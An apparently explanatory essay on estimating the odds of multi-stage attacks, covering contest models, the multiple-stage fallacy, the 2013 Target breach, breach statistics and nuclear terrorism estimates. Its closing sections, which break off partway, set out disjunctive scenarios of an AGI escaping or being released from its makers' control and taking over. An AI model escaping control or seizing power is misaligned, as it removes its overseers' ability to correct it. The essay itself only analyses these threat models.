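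In their model, each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. Suppose there are four fronts, and holding them all is worth 200 to the defender while winning at least one is worth 40 to the attacker. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan, the defender spends five times as much as the attacker on every front. The defender then has an 83% chance of holding each front and a 48% chance of holding all four. This is the same formula as for routes, with each front counted as a route with one stage.

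With more fronts, or an attacker who values winning more, the defender may do best to give up. Multiply the value the attacker places on the prize by one less than the number of fronts. If the defender values his own prize at less than that, his expected gain is zero and he sometimes spends nothing. To avoid this with four fronts, he must value his prize at least three times as highly as the attacker does, and with ten fronts at least nine times. Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts, the defender's expected gain is zero even if he has an advantage on every front.

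*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) uses a different model, in which the side that commits more to a target wins it outright and each side has a fixed average budget. The defender of *n* targets does as well as if he had a single target and faced an attacker with *n* times the budget. With ten targets, he keeps the system secure 5% of the time if the budgets are equal, and he needs ten times the attacker's budget for even odds. His best plan is to choose an amount at random and put that same amount on every target, while the attacker puts everything on one target picked at random.

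People roughly follow these predictions. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, had 96 Purdue University students play for real money with four targets. When the higher spender won a target outright, attackers went for at most one target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicts. When a lottery weighted by spending decided the winner, they should have attacked all four, but in almost 45% of cases they attacked only one. The experimenters suggest that players may have focused on needing only one success. Raising the attacker's prize from 40 to 80 increased the attacker's success rate from 51% to 68% in the lottery version and from 33% to 68% in the version where the higher spender won. In the lottery version with the larger prize, defenders abandoned all four targets 12% of the time, against a prediction of 17%.

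These models assume the maxim, because the attacker wins the contest by winning one target at one moment. They show how bad a defender's position is when each route has a single stage, but not how many stages real routes have. Paarporn and Marden also describe the reverse case, in which the defender has three lines of communication, each running through four relay points, and needs to keep only one open. The attacker then has to break all three, so a defender who keeps spares can turn the attacker's OR into an AND.

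### Multiplying too far

The formulas are only as good as the numbers put into them, and people who estimate probabilities for long chains tend to make a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, named the "multiple-stage fallacy". The main account, *Multiple stage fallacy* on the technical explainer website Arbital, uses the example of an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures his chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

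Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that the probabilities must be conditional. The chance of passing stage five must assume that Trump has already surprised everyone by passing the first four, in which case he is a stronger candidate than Silver had thought in August. People find it hard to revise their views that far for a hypothetical surprise. They also treat stages as compulsory when there are ways around them. Trump won enough delegates to make the sixth stage, a fight at the convention, unnecessary. Finally, people drift from extreme numbers towards the middle of the scale, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

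Failing to condition on the stages already passed is the common-cause problem in another form. In the earlier example of a route with seven stages and a monitoring system that is down 5% of the time, an analyst could reasonably say before the attack that the attacker has about a 70% chance at each stage. But if he has already passed six, the chance that the system is down has risen from 5% to 31%, and his chance at the seventh is 79%. After fourteen stages, his chance at the next one would be 97%. An analyst who keeps using 70% is making the same mistake as Silver.

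Multiplication is still valid here, because the probability that A, B and C all happen is exactly the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given both. The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of his chances of revival after cryonic freezing "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every figure on the earlier ones and had seen no serious alternative to the main route. He granted that it is hard to imagine oneself into the later stages, and that his first version had made failure "for other reasons" far too likely. Still, he thought that listing the steps was better than guessing at the whole. Businesses often use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and he said that it works quite well, though he gave no figures.

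An estimate of the danger from AI shows how much depends on the inputs. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and split their argument into five steps. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works on getting AI systems to share human goals, wrote a reply that lists them:

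| Way in which things could turn out well | Chance, given that the earlier ones failed |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superhuman AI agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% |
| Better methods fix their goals | 70% |
| They are caught in a near miss and people shut them down | 60% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Multiplying the chances of failure (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) gives 2.6%, which the blogger considered appallingly high. He knew about the fallacy and denied committing it: "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He also pointed out that people make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply.

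The blogger had recommended taking an "outside view" of each step, starting from how uncertain such claims usually are. Harms thought this was exactly how middling numbers get into such estimates. He also thought the list left out other routes to the same outcome, such as an AI that faithfully serves a murderous owner (which the blogger had estimated separately, at 8%), a gradual loss of power, and things nobody has thought of. The two 70% figures look especially open to Yudkowsky's objection. If ordinary training has failed to give AI systems acceptable goals, that is some evidence that the problem is hard, so better methods are less likely to work too. Lowering both figures to 50%, and the chance of a shutdown to 40%, would raise the result from 2.6% to about 11%.

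Most of the blogger's "stages" are premises in the sense used earlier. The first three concern whether there will ever be a capable AI with dangerous goals, and together they imply about an 8% chance that there will. The last two concern what happens if such an AI tries to take power, and the blogger's figures imply a 32% chance that it succeeds. Someone could therefore accept the overall 2.6% and still think human defences against a hostile AI are rather poor.

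### Adding too many routes

The reverse error is to count too many routes or assign each one too high a probability. Suppose an attacker has fifty independent routes, each with a true chance of 1%. The combined chance is about 39%. An analyst who uses 5% because 1% sounds overconfident gets 92%. The same reluctance to use extreme numbers that made the total too small in the stage calculation makes it too large here.

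Harms used a case of this kind against the blogger's method. Suppose someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving superhuman AI year by year for a century. For a distant year such as 2093, 99% seems a modest guess. If every year gets the same figure, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%, even though the person had no reason for any of the hundred estimates.

Adding the chances of the routes gives too high a total. Ten routes at about 8.2% each add up to 82%, but the chance that at least one works is 58% if the routes are independent. The sum is higher because it counts occasions when more than one route would have worked more than once. Routes are not independent when they share a stage. A burglar might get through the back door by picking the lock, using a stolen key or finding it left open, but all three routes then lead past the same dog, and if the dog is awake, all three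 fail.

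## How often do defenders use their chances in real intrusions?

The formulas for routes and stages depend on how often defenders stop an attacker at each stage, and nobody has a good figure for this in real intrusions. The available evidence is case studies and yearly statistics from companies that collect data on break-ins. The theft of customer data from the American retailer Target in late 2013 is an especially useful case because Target's own software detected the intruders several times before any data left the network.

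### Target, stage by stage

*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee, traces the theft through Lockheed Martin's seven phases of an attack. Target had not finished its own investigation, so the staff relied on press reports and security firms' analyses, and several of the steps they describe are guesses.

The intruders started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that could log in to Target's network to send bills and manage projects. Simple web searches brought up Target's pages for suppliers, and files there contained enough hidden detail for an outsider to map the company's internal network. The staff suggested that Target could have published less, though Target could hardly have told the intruders' searches from those of contractors seeking work.

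At least two months before the theft, the intruders emailed Fazio files that probably contained password-stealing software. Better-trained employees might have reported the emails, and antivirus software that checks files as they arrive might have caught the files. Fazio reportedly used the free version of an antivirus program, which lacked this feature and was meant only for home users. The staff listed the antivirus software as a defence against weaponization, but Fazio's first chance to stop the attack came at delivery.

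Target had a chance here too. If it had required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, a stolen password alone would not have let the intruders in. A former manager said that Target rarely asked this of its smaller contractors. The card industry's security rules required a second proof for remote access to payment systems, but the billing system that Fazio probably used was not a payment system. Target passed an assessment of its compliance with those rules in September 2013.

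The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November. They may have used a default account from a piece of management software to get from the suppliers' system to the tills. The staff thought Target could have removed such accounts, kept its most sensitive systems apart from the rest, and let only approved programs run on its machines. By 30 November most of the tills were running malware that copied card details from memory before the tills sent them for payment. Criminals sold the basic version of this malware online for about $2,000, and Visa had warned retailers about this kind of program in April and August.

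The intruders also needed a connection to the outside, which stricter filtering of internet traffic might have cut, and a way to get the data out. Over about two weeks from 2 December, they sent 11 gigabytes to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia. They sent it between 10 am and 6 pm, presumably to hide it among the traffic of busy shops. Allowing Target's machines to upload files only to a short list of servers would have blocked this, however the intruders had got in.

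### Alerts that nobody acted on

Target had bought intrusion detection software from the security firm FireEye as well as antivirus software from Symantec, and both noticed the intruders.

| Date in 2013 | What the intruders did | What the defenders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Entered the network | Nothing |
| 15–28 November | Tried their malware on a few tills | About 28 November, Symantec's software flagged suspicious behaviour on a server |
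| 30 November | Installed software on the same server to carry the card data out | FireEye's software raised urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | Updated that software twice and began sending data out | FireEye's software raised more alerts |
| 12 December | Were still sending data | The US Department of Justice told Target about the theft |
| 15 December | Lost their access | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware |

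The Department of Justice called Target thirty days after the intruders got in. Target had about two days to act between the first FireEye alerts and the first upload of stolen data, or four if its staff had followed up the Symantec warning. FireEye's software had also identified the addresses of the servers that would receive the data.

The Senate staff could not establish why nobody responded. FireEye's alert used the generic label "malware.binary", and the staff thought Target's security team might have dismissed it if the system often raised false alarms. Target also had not let the software delete malware automatically. John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told the committee the company was asking whether "different judgments may have led to different outcomes", according to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014).

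The Target case is evidence against the idea that one detection is enough to stop an intrusion. Target's software detected the intruders repeatedly, and they still took the data. Buying detection from two companies helped little because both sent their warnings to the same security team. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the team was a common cause of failure at several stages.

The staff's list of missed chances is less damning than it looks, though. They already knew about the theft, so they could tell which alerts mattered, and they didn't say how many other alerts Target's team received that week. They also couldn't show that any single measure would have ended the attack. If FireEye's software had deleted the malware on 30 November, the intruders would still have had their access and their malware on the tills. They might have tried another way to get the data out, although an analyst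 who looked into the deletion might well have found them first.

### What the yearly statistics show

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, meaning the time from intrusion to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained jobs as remote IT staff.

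In 52% of the cases the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% the year before. The other victims learned of the intrusion from somebody else, as Target had, with 34% told by an outsider and 14% by the attackers. Victims that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Those told by an outsider learned of it after 25 days, according to a summary on longform.social.

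Dwell time can be short even when defenders fail. In 44% of the ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, the victim learned about the intrusion from the criminals. Mandiant stops counting dwell time at that point, even though the defenders have missed every chance. If criminals worked twice as fast and defenders noticed no more than they do now, the median dwell time would fall.

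Mandiant also measured how quickly one group passes its access to another. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, often with fake browser updates or malicious advertisements, and then let a second group, such as a ransomware gang, take over. The median time between entry and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools while it breaks in. The second group still has to find its way round the network, so damage takes longer than 22 seconds. But defenders have lost the hours they used to have to remove a minor infection before more dangerous people could use it.

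Speed also matters in fixing software flaws. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers exploited new flaws on average about seven days before a patch existed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, down from 38%, and that the median time to a complete fix was 43 days, up from 32.

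Verizon's sample is much larger than Mandiant's and less uniform. Almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supplied data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of them. They got in with stolen or guessed passwords in 13%, but such passwords played some part in 39%.

The two samples differ on phishing. In Mandiant's cases, email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions to 6% in a year, while phone calls rose to 11%. Kutscher attributes the fall to better automatic filters, which would make it a clear example of attackers changing one step after defenders blocked it. Verizon's figure stayed at 16%. The difference may come from which victims report to each company, or from how each defines phishing.

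Neither sample includes an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Companies call Mandiant after they find or hear of a break-in, so an intruder who entered in 2023 and is still undetected adds nothing to its median, which probably makes intruders look easier to find than they are. Attacks that a filter or an analyst stopped early are also missing, because nobody hires investigators for them, and that makes defenders look worse. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a breach enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and a contributor passes it on. Neither set of figures therefore gives the chance of stopping an attacker at each stage.

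Even the average length of an intrusion depends on how it is measured. IBM's mean time to identify and contain a breach is 247 days, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. This is longer than Mandiant's 14 days partly because IBM also counts the time it takes to contain the intruder. A mean also gives more weight to very long cases. If nine intrusions last 14 days each and a tenth lasts five years, the median is 14 days and the mean is about 195.

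### When a stage is a real chance

These cases suggest that a stage gives defenders a real chance only if they can see what the intruder is doing and recognise it as an intrusion, have time to respond, and are able and willing to act.

Defenders most obviously lack visibility when a stage takes place on somebody else's computer. Target could not see the emails that reached Fazio. Defenders also lack visibility on equipment that monitoring software cannot cover, such as the devices that connect a company's network to the internet. Mandiant found intruders hiding a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on such devices for an average of 393 days. Many companies keep their records for only 90 days, so the evidence of how the backdoor got there was gone by the time they discovered it.

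Real intrusions are hard to recognize because they are rare. As an invented example, suppose detection software examines 200,000 harmless events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, raising 200 false alarms. If there is also one real alarm and the team investigates 40 alerts at random, it has a 20% chance of picking the real one. An intruder who sets off one such alarm a day for five days has a 67% chance of being caught, which illustrates Bejtlich's point about evidence piling up. But that figure assumes the team chooses afresh each day, and an analyst who dismissed "malware.binary" on Saturday will probably dismiss it again on Monday.

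Defenders have time to act only if a stage of the attack lasts longer than their response takes. Target's team had two days, enough to read an alert and disconnect a server. A hand-over that takes 22 seconds leaves time only for an automatic response, and companies hesitate to allow automatic responses because software that deletes the wrong file can stop the tills from working.

Once defenders understand a problem, they must still be able and willing to fix it. Verizon's patching figures help measure this, since the flaws it tracked were on a public list of those under attack. The median organisation had 16 of them to fix in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier. In every year Verizon examined, 60% to 70% of the vulnerable installations were still unpatched a week after detection. Verizon suspects that this is close to a limit on how fast organisations can patch, and advises choosing the right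 flaws to fix first.

The defender needs all four conditions, so their probabilities multiply, provided that each is the probability of that condition holding when the earlier ones do. If each is 75%, the defender stops the attacker at about 32% of stages, close to the 30% in the earlier example, and the attacker has a 7% chance of passing seven independent stages. Suppose instead that the team acts on only one in ten of the intrusions it recognises in time. The chance of stopping the attacker at each stage drops to about 4%, and the attacker gets through all seven 74% of the time. Perfect visibility would reduce that only to 67%. A company in this position gains little from buying more detection software. Target, which already had two detection products reporting the same server, was probably in a similar position.

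### What attack and defence cost

Even a defender who could meet all four conditions might find doing so too expensive. International relations scholars discuss this as the offence-defence balance, a concept the political scientist Robert Jervis introduced in 1978 to judge how likely states are to fight. A common rule for land warfare is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many people believe computer networks favour the attacker instead.

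Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) rejects any single answer. It compares the value of an operation minus its cost for each side, and argues that the result depends on the skills of the organisations involved. Its main case is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, which Slayton estimated had very probably cost the attackers much more than the defenders. Her estimate relies on assumptions because the governments involved have not published their costs. Stealing files is far simpler than making machines fail in a precise way, and she thought poor management by defenders explained much of the success of ordinary attacks.

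Stuxnet is still a reason not to rely on cost to deter attackers. Slayton also estimated that both sides valued success at about a hundred times what they spent, so the expense probably had little influence on the decision to attack. Adding stages makes an attack more expensive, which may send a card thief to another target, but a state that wants one particular target may pay the extra cost.

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay (2015), in *Weaving Tangled Webs*, attributed the attacker's apparent advantage to deception. An intruder succeeds by passing for a legitimate user or program, and fails once the disguise is discovered. Defenders can deceive too, as Bianco also pointed out, so the advantage isn't inherent to attackers. The Target case fits this account quite well. The intruders had a valid password, gave their malware the name of a legitimate product and sent the data out during business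 hours, but the detection software still flagged the intrusion.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn (2025) lists nine advantages for each side and asks how AI might change each one. Both claims in this dispute appear, "Attackers Only Need One Success" as an advantage for attackers and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" as one for defenders. Lohn also credits defenders with being able to observe their own networks and notes that attacks take time. But attackers choose when to attack, and defenders have to keep their systems running reliably.

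Lohn considers several levels of AI progress, from today's abilities to systems that break what now look like hard limits, and asks who would have access to them. He identifies 44 ways AI may change the contest between attackers and defenders. He concludes that there is no single answer, because AI will strengthen some of the arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged, but he calls these judgements preliminary. Cost comparisons are no firmer, because published estimates of what attacks cost differ by a factor of a million.

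The four conditions show why AI could help both defenders and attackers. An AI system that investigated every alert could have looked into Target's on 30 November, but an AI attacker that carried out an intrusion in minutes would leave a human team no time to act on anything they noticed.

Defence at every stage also needs people. Lohn writes that large companies can keep skilled teams on watch around the clock, while smaller ones cannot afford large teams or the most talented staff. A firm like Fazio would have nobody to run most of the defences in a seven-row table, even if it bought them. The intruder's dilemma may therefore describe an attack on a bank much better than one on a refrigeration contractor.

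Small firms can buy some of this protection. Security companies watch many clients, and software makers repair flaws for all their customers. Some of the most useful measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, are also fairly cheap. But Verizon found that only 23% of the outside firms it examined had fully fixed missing or badly configured second proofs on their cloud accounts.

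This is a problem for large companies too, because intruders can reach them through their suppliers. Suppliers or other outside parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's sample, a share 60% higher than the year before. Target had money, staff and two detection products, but its intruders got in with a contractor's password.

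## What did the same dispute about nuclear terrorism show?

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb, so the scholars who argued in the 2000s about how likely that was had almost no cases to study, whereas people who argue about network intrusions have thousands. Some of the scholars stressed the many ways terrorists could succeed, and others the many things that could go wrong for them.

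Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense, gave the best-known warning. In his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), he wrote that if governments kept doing only what they were doing, terrorists would more likely than not destroy the heart of a great city with a nuclear bomb within a decade. He defended that estimate in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), pointing to 130 research reactors in 40 developing and transitional countries that still held material for a bomb.

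Michael Levi made what amounts to the kill-chain argument in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2007 book for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The plotters must get hold of a weapon or the material for one, make it work, bring it to the target and set it off, and a defence needs to succeed at only one of these stages. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of the book, takes its name from the rule that whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong. When Levi presented the book at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, he argued that slightly raising the chance of failure at every stage can cut the total risk substantially. For example, a group with an 80% chance at each of four stages succeeds 41% of the time, and at 70% it succeeds 24% of the time.

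Levi also expected imperfect defences to stop some plots from starting. Many terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, seem cautious about operations, and members who are willing to die may not want to die for a plan that will probably fail. He therefore favoured police stings against people trying to buy nuclear material, because a buyer who suspects every seller may give up.

### Twenty steps and three steps

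The political scientist John Mueller was far more sceptical. His 2008 conference paper, "The Atomic Terrorist", listed twenty steps that a group would have to complete in what he considered the most likely plot, and put its chance of success at worse than one in a million. An even chance at each step gives odds of about one in 1,050,000 (0.5²⁰), and a one-in-three chance gives about one in 3.5 billion.

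Matthew Bunn, who worked at the Harvard centre that Allison directed, also multiplied the probabilities of successive steps. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, estimated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in a decade. He assumed that two groups worldwide were capable of such an attack and that each had a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which comes to an average of six attempts in ten years. Each attempt would follow one of four paths to the weapon or material.

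| Path | Share of attempts | Chance of getting the material |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% |

Averaged over the four paths, an attempt has a 20% chance of getting the material. Bunn then gave the group a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating that bomb. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, and six attempts give

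1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ ≈ 0.29

Bunn called these inputs "one plausible estimate" and invited readers to put in their own. Some look high given his own evidence. He knew of three to six attempts in fifteen years, or a 10% to 20% chance per year for each of two groups, and he used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. He found no confirmed attack by outside terrorists that was clearly meant to steal nuclear material, and no known smuggling case that came close to a sale to a real buyer. He added that thieves with real buyers may be the ones who never get caught.

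Changing the inputs one or two at a time shows which ones matter. The last two rows below are Bunn's own variants, and the others use his formula with new numbers.

| Change to Bunn's inputs | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Two attempts instead of six | 11% |
| Four attempts instead of six | 21% |
| Every attempt uses an insider | 41% |
| Chance of delivering and detonating the bomb halved | 16% |
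| Theft half as likely to work, black-market purchase 40% less likely, a fifth fewer attempts | 14% |
| Getting the material and making the bomb each half as likely to work | 8% |

The last row supports Levi, even though the model came from the side more worried about nuclear terrorism. Halving what gets past the defences at only two stages cuts the risk by almost three quarters. In another variant, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. Bunn reported that this lowers the risk from 29% to 9.4%, but he applied the 40% cut by mistake to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance of success per attempt. The correct result is about 15%.

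### Why the answers differ so much

Bunn's chance of success per attempt is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's. The number of attempts explains almost none of the gap between their overall estimates, because six attempts at Mueller's odds would still give only about six chances in a million. Bunn's steps are, on average, harder than Mueller's, which each have an even chance of success, but there are only three of them, compared with Mueller's twenty. To match Bunn's chance of success over twenty steps, a group would need about an 87% chance at each. The two men therefore disagree about whether a capable group would be very likely to pass most of Mueller's steps or would have only an even chance at each.

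Mueller's multiplication also treats the steps as independent, which they can't be if some groups are much better than others. Suppose one group in a hundred has the skill and contacts to pass each step 95% of the time, while the rest have a 50% chance at each. The average chance at the first step is still only about 50%. But a strong group gets through all twenty steps 36% of the time, which raises the overall chance to about one in 280, almost 4,000 times the original figure. The multiple-stage fallacy involves this same mistake of not conditioning each stage on success at the earlier ones.

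Levi's work offers a partial answer. At the Wilson Center he criticised people who credit terrorists with nearly superhuman skills and assume that a group which has obtained the material will also solve the scientific and engineering problems that follow. Skill at bribing guards is weak evidence that a group can do the physics. Success at one step should therefore raise the estimated chance of success a good deal for similar steps, but only a little for very different ones.

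### Steps that a group can skip

Allison objected that Mueller had misunderstood how to assess such risks. Some of the twenty steps come before a group could even try to get the material, so any group that makes an attempt has already passed them. Others are unnecessary, such as having a technically sophisticated team waiting in the target country.

Both objections are fair, but they explain little of the difference between the estimates. If five of the twenty steps are removed, the chance of success at even odds for each remaining step rises to about one in 33,000. Allison would have to remove sixteen steps to reach Bunn's figure. The preparatory steps still matter when an analyst counts only groups that have passed them, because failures at those steps reduce the number of attempts.

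Allison's third objection was to Mueller's assumption that somebody would notice the theft, so that the thieves would have pursuers. Nobody had reported the material missing in any of the 18 confirmed seizures of stolen weapons-usable material. A stage does little to stop a thief if nobody is watching. But the authorities later seized the material in all 18 cases, and the layered defence Levi wanted relies on such later chances to stop thieves. The seizures can't show how many thefts were never noticed.

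A group can also replace a hard step with an easier one. Bunn expected terrorists to choose the method they thought most likely to work and the worst-guarded site they could find, so security at the weakest site matters much more than the average. Some research reactors had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Mueller's list covers a single plot, but a group that could not steal material might try to buy some or look for a finished weapon. Potter, who admired Levi's book, complained that it largely ignored the thousands of smaller nuclear weapons in the Russian and American arsenals. Bunn also warned that groups might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and that nobody knows how far they could go.

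All these paths still require the material or a weapon containing it, so they all pass through the places that store it. The two sides largely agreed on the importance of security there. Allison's slogan was "no nuclear material, no nuclear bomb", and Levi also put security at the source first. They disagreed about how much defences at later stages add. Bunn thought they added little because stolen material could be anywhere, and he compared defending the US border to a football team defending its own goal line if that line were thousands of kilometres long.

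### What cocaine shows about attempts

Allison and Levi both used the drug trade to judge whether smugglers could bring a bomb into the United States, and reached opposite conclusions. Allison reported that about 275 tonnes of cocaine a year reached Mexico on its way north and that the authorities seized about 36 tonnes, or 13%. He saw no reason why a bomb would be much harder to smuggle. Levi cited American estimates that only 35% to 70% of the cocaine leaving South America for the United States arrived.

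The estimates cover different parts of the journey, but the number of shipments matters more. A cartel that loses four of ten loads still makes a large profit, while a terrorist group with enough material for one bomb faces a 30% to 65% chance of losing all of it. Border controls that barely affect the drug trade might therefore deter a cautious group, as Levi thought, although a nuclear smuggler may also choose quieter routes than a cartel can.

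The number of attempts also depends on how many groups want a bomb. Mueller thought terrorists had shown "only limited desire" for one. Allison answered that Osama bin Laden had called getting weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998 and had discussed nuclear weapons with two Pakistani nuclear scientists. This is good evidence that one group was trying, but little evidence of how far it could have got.

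### Years without an attack

No terrorist nuclear attack has happened since these estimates appeared, but this is only modest evidence for the sceptics. Bunn's inputs implied about a 50% chance of no attack in the twenty years from 2006. Anyone who gave Bunn's and Mueller's models equal weight in 2006 should now give Bunn's about a third.

The years without an attack are stronger evidence against the largest estimates. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. At that rate, the world had less than a 2% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Allison's figure of over 50% per decade implied less than a 25% chance of two decades without an attack, but his forecast applied only if governments changed nothing, and they spent billions of dollars on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016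 alone. The absence of an attack doesn't show whether the world was lucky or reduced the risk, a question Allison raised in an article published by NDU Press (2018), the press of the US National Defense University.

Some participants thought the exact probability of an attack hardly mattered. In his blog post *More Nuclear Terrorism*, Lewis noted that Levi and Allison, who had debated this probability online, both called it more or less beside the point because even a small chance of such a catastrophe deserves attention. Allison later wrote that the difference between 1% and 20% is relatively unimportant for deciding how to respond.

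Spending billions on prevention is reasonable within Bunn's range of estimates. He put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% chance over a decade means an expected loss of $40 billion. At Mueller's one-in-a-million chance per attempt, the expected loss from six attempts would be about $23 million, which would not justify spending billions. Anyone setting a budget therefore has to judge whether the sceptics are right about the steps an attacker must complete.

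### Comparing estimates

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates of the yearly probability of an attack ran from one in three billion, taken from Mueller, to more than one in two, taken from Allison. Part of that spread comes from mixing units, because Allison's figure was for a decade, equivalent to about 7% a year, and Mueller's was for one plot. Even after correcting for this, the estimates differ by a factor of many millions.

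Downes and Hobbs concluded that nobody can meaningfully put a number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. Insurers can set premiums for young drivers from large records of past accidents, but no such record exists for this risk. An analyst can only express a degree of belief, and two analysts can hold very different beliefs without either making a mathematical error. Downes and Hobbs still thought models could show where people disagree and what to study next, especially how terrorists make decisions and adapt to security measures.

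Models can do that only if analysts set them out in comparable ways. An analyst needs to name each step and say what it includes, because one of Bunn's steps may contain several of Mueller's. The estimate for each step should assume that the group has passed the earlier ones, and the analyst should say which steps are optional and what a group could do instead. The analyst also needs to estimate the number of attempts separately, including whether a group that fails can try again, and to decide when an attempt begins. If a group gives up because it can't recruit the people it needs, that can count as a failed step or as a serious attempt that never happened, but counting it as both would make the danger look smaller than it is.

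## Why might an AI need only one route to takeover?

Much of the writing on AI risk has described a single scenario, in which a research group builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities. The AGI becomes far more intelligent than people, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. Like Mueller's twenty-step plot, this scenario is easy to attack because every detail has to come true. Kaj Sotala's (2018) *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* accepts that criticism and instead describes paths of the form "A or B or C", any of which could end badly.

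The chapter Sotala was summarising appeared in Polish in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*. It opens with Schneier's "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system as a determined attacker would. For AI, Sotala takes this to mean looking for ways things could go wrong, since a plausible idea for doing something safely doesn't make it safe.

### Alternatives at every step

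| Part of the scenario | Sotala's alternatives |
|---|---|
| How AI becomes capable | A rapid rise in ability, by one AI or collectively; a few dangerous skills; a gradual shift of power |
| How it becomes free to act | It escapes; its makers release it; it stays confined but is in control in practice |
| How strong it is when it turns on humans | Strong enough to dominate the world; strong enough to cause a catastrophe, which he sets at ten million deaths or more |
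| How many AIs there are | One; several |

An AI need not surpass humans at everything to take over. Sotala thought that skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulation might be enough, and that the level needed depends on how good the world's defences are. The AI also doesn't have to escape, because its makers might release it to make money, to commit crimes, on ethical grounds, because they are confident it is safe, or because they are desperate, for instance if they are dying.

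Each of these alternatives covers only part of a scenario, so none is a complete route. An AI has to become capable and also become free to act. In the terms of Schneier's attack trees, Sotala's table joins several OR nodes with an AND.

Suppose a takeover requires three things, and an AI has four ways of getting each, all independent and each with a 20% chance of working. Its chance of getting any given thing is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and its chance of getting all three is 21%. With only one way of getting each, its chance of getting all three would be 0.8%. Treating the 64 possible combinations as independent routes, each with a 0.8% chance, would give 40%, which is nearly twice the correct figure because the combinations share parts. Defenders could block all 64 by blocking the four ways of getting just one of the three things.

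The alternatives can also make each other more likely. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), a forerunner of the chapter, Sotala pointed out that an AI that had gradually gained great power might then find a way to become far more powerful. His summary of the chapter gives no probability for any alternative, so it is better evidence that critics of the single story have left something out than that takeover is likely.

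### Ruin as any one failure

Nate Soares also calls catastrophe disjunctive, but he means something else by it. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, was answering people who thought he was predicting an unlikely disaster. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only misaligned AI and leaving out deliberate misuse, because so much has to go right:

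- There must be a way to use an early AGI that keeps the world from being destroyed. A leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out.
- Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisation that builds the AGI must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

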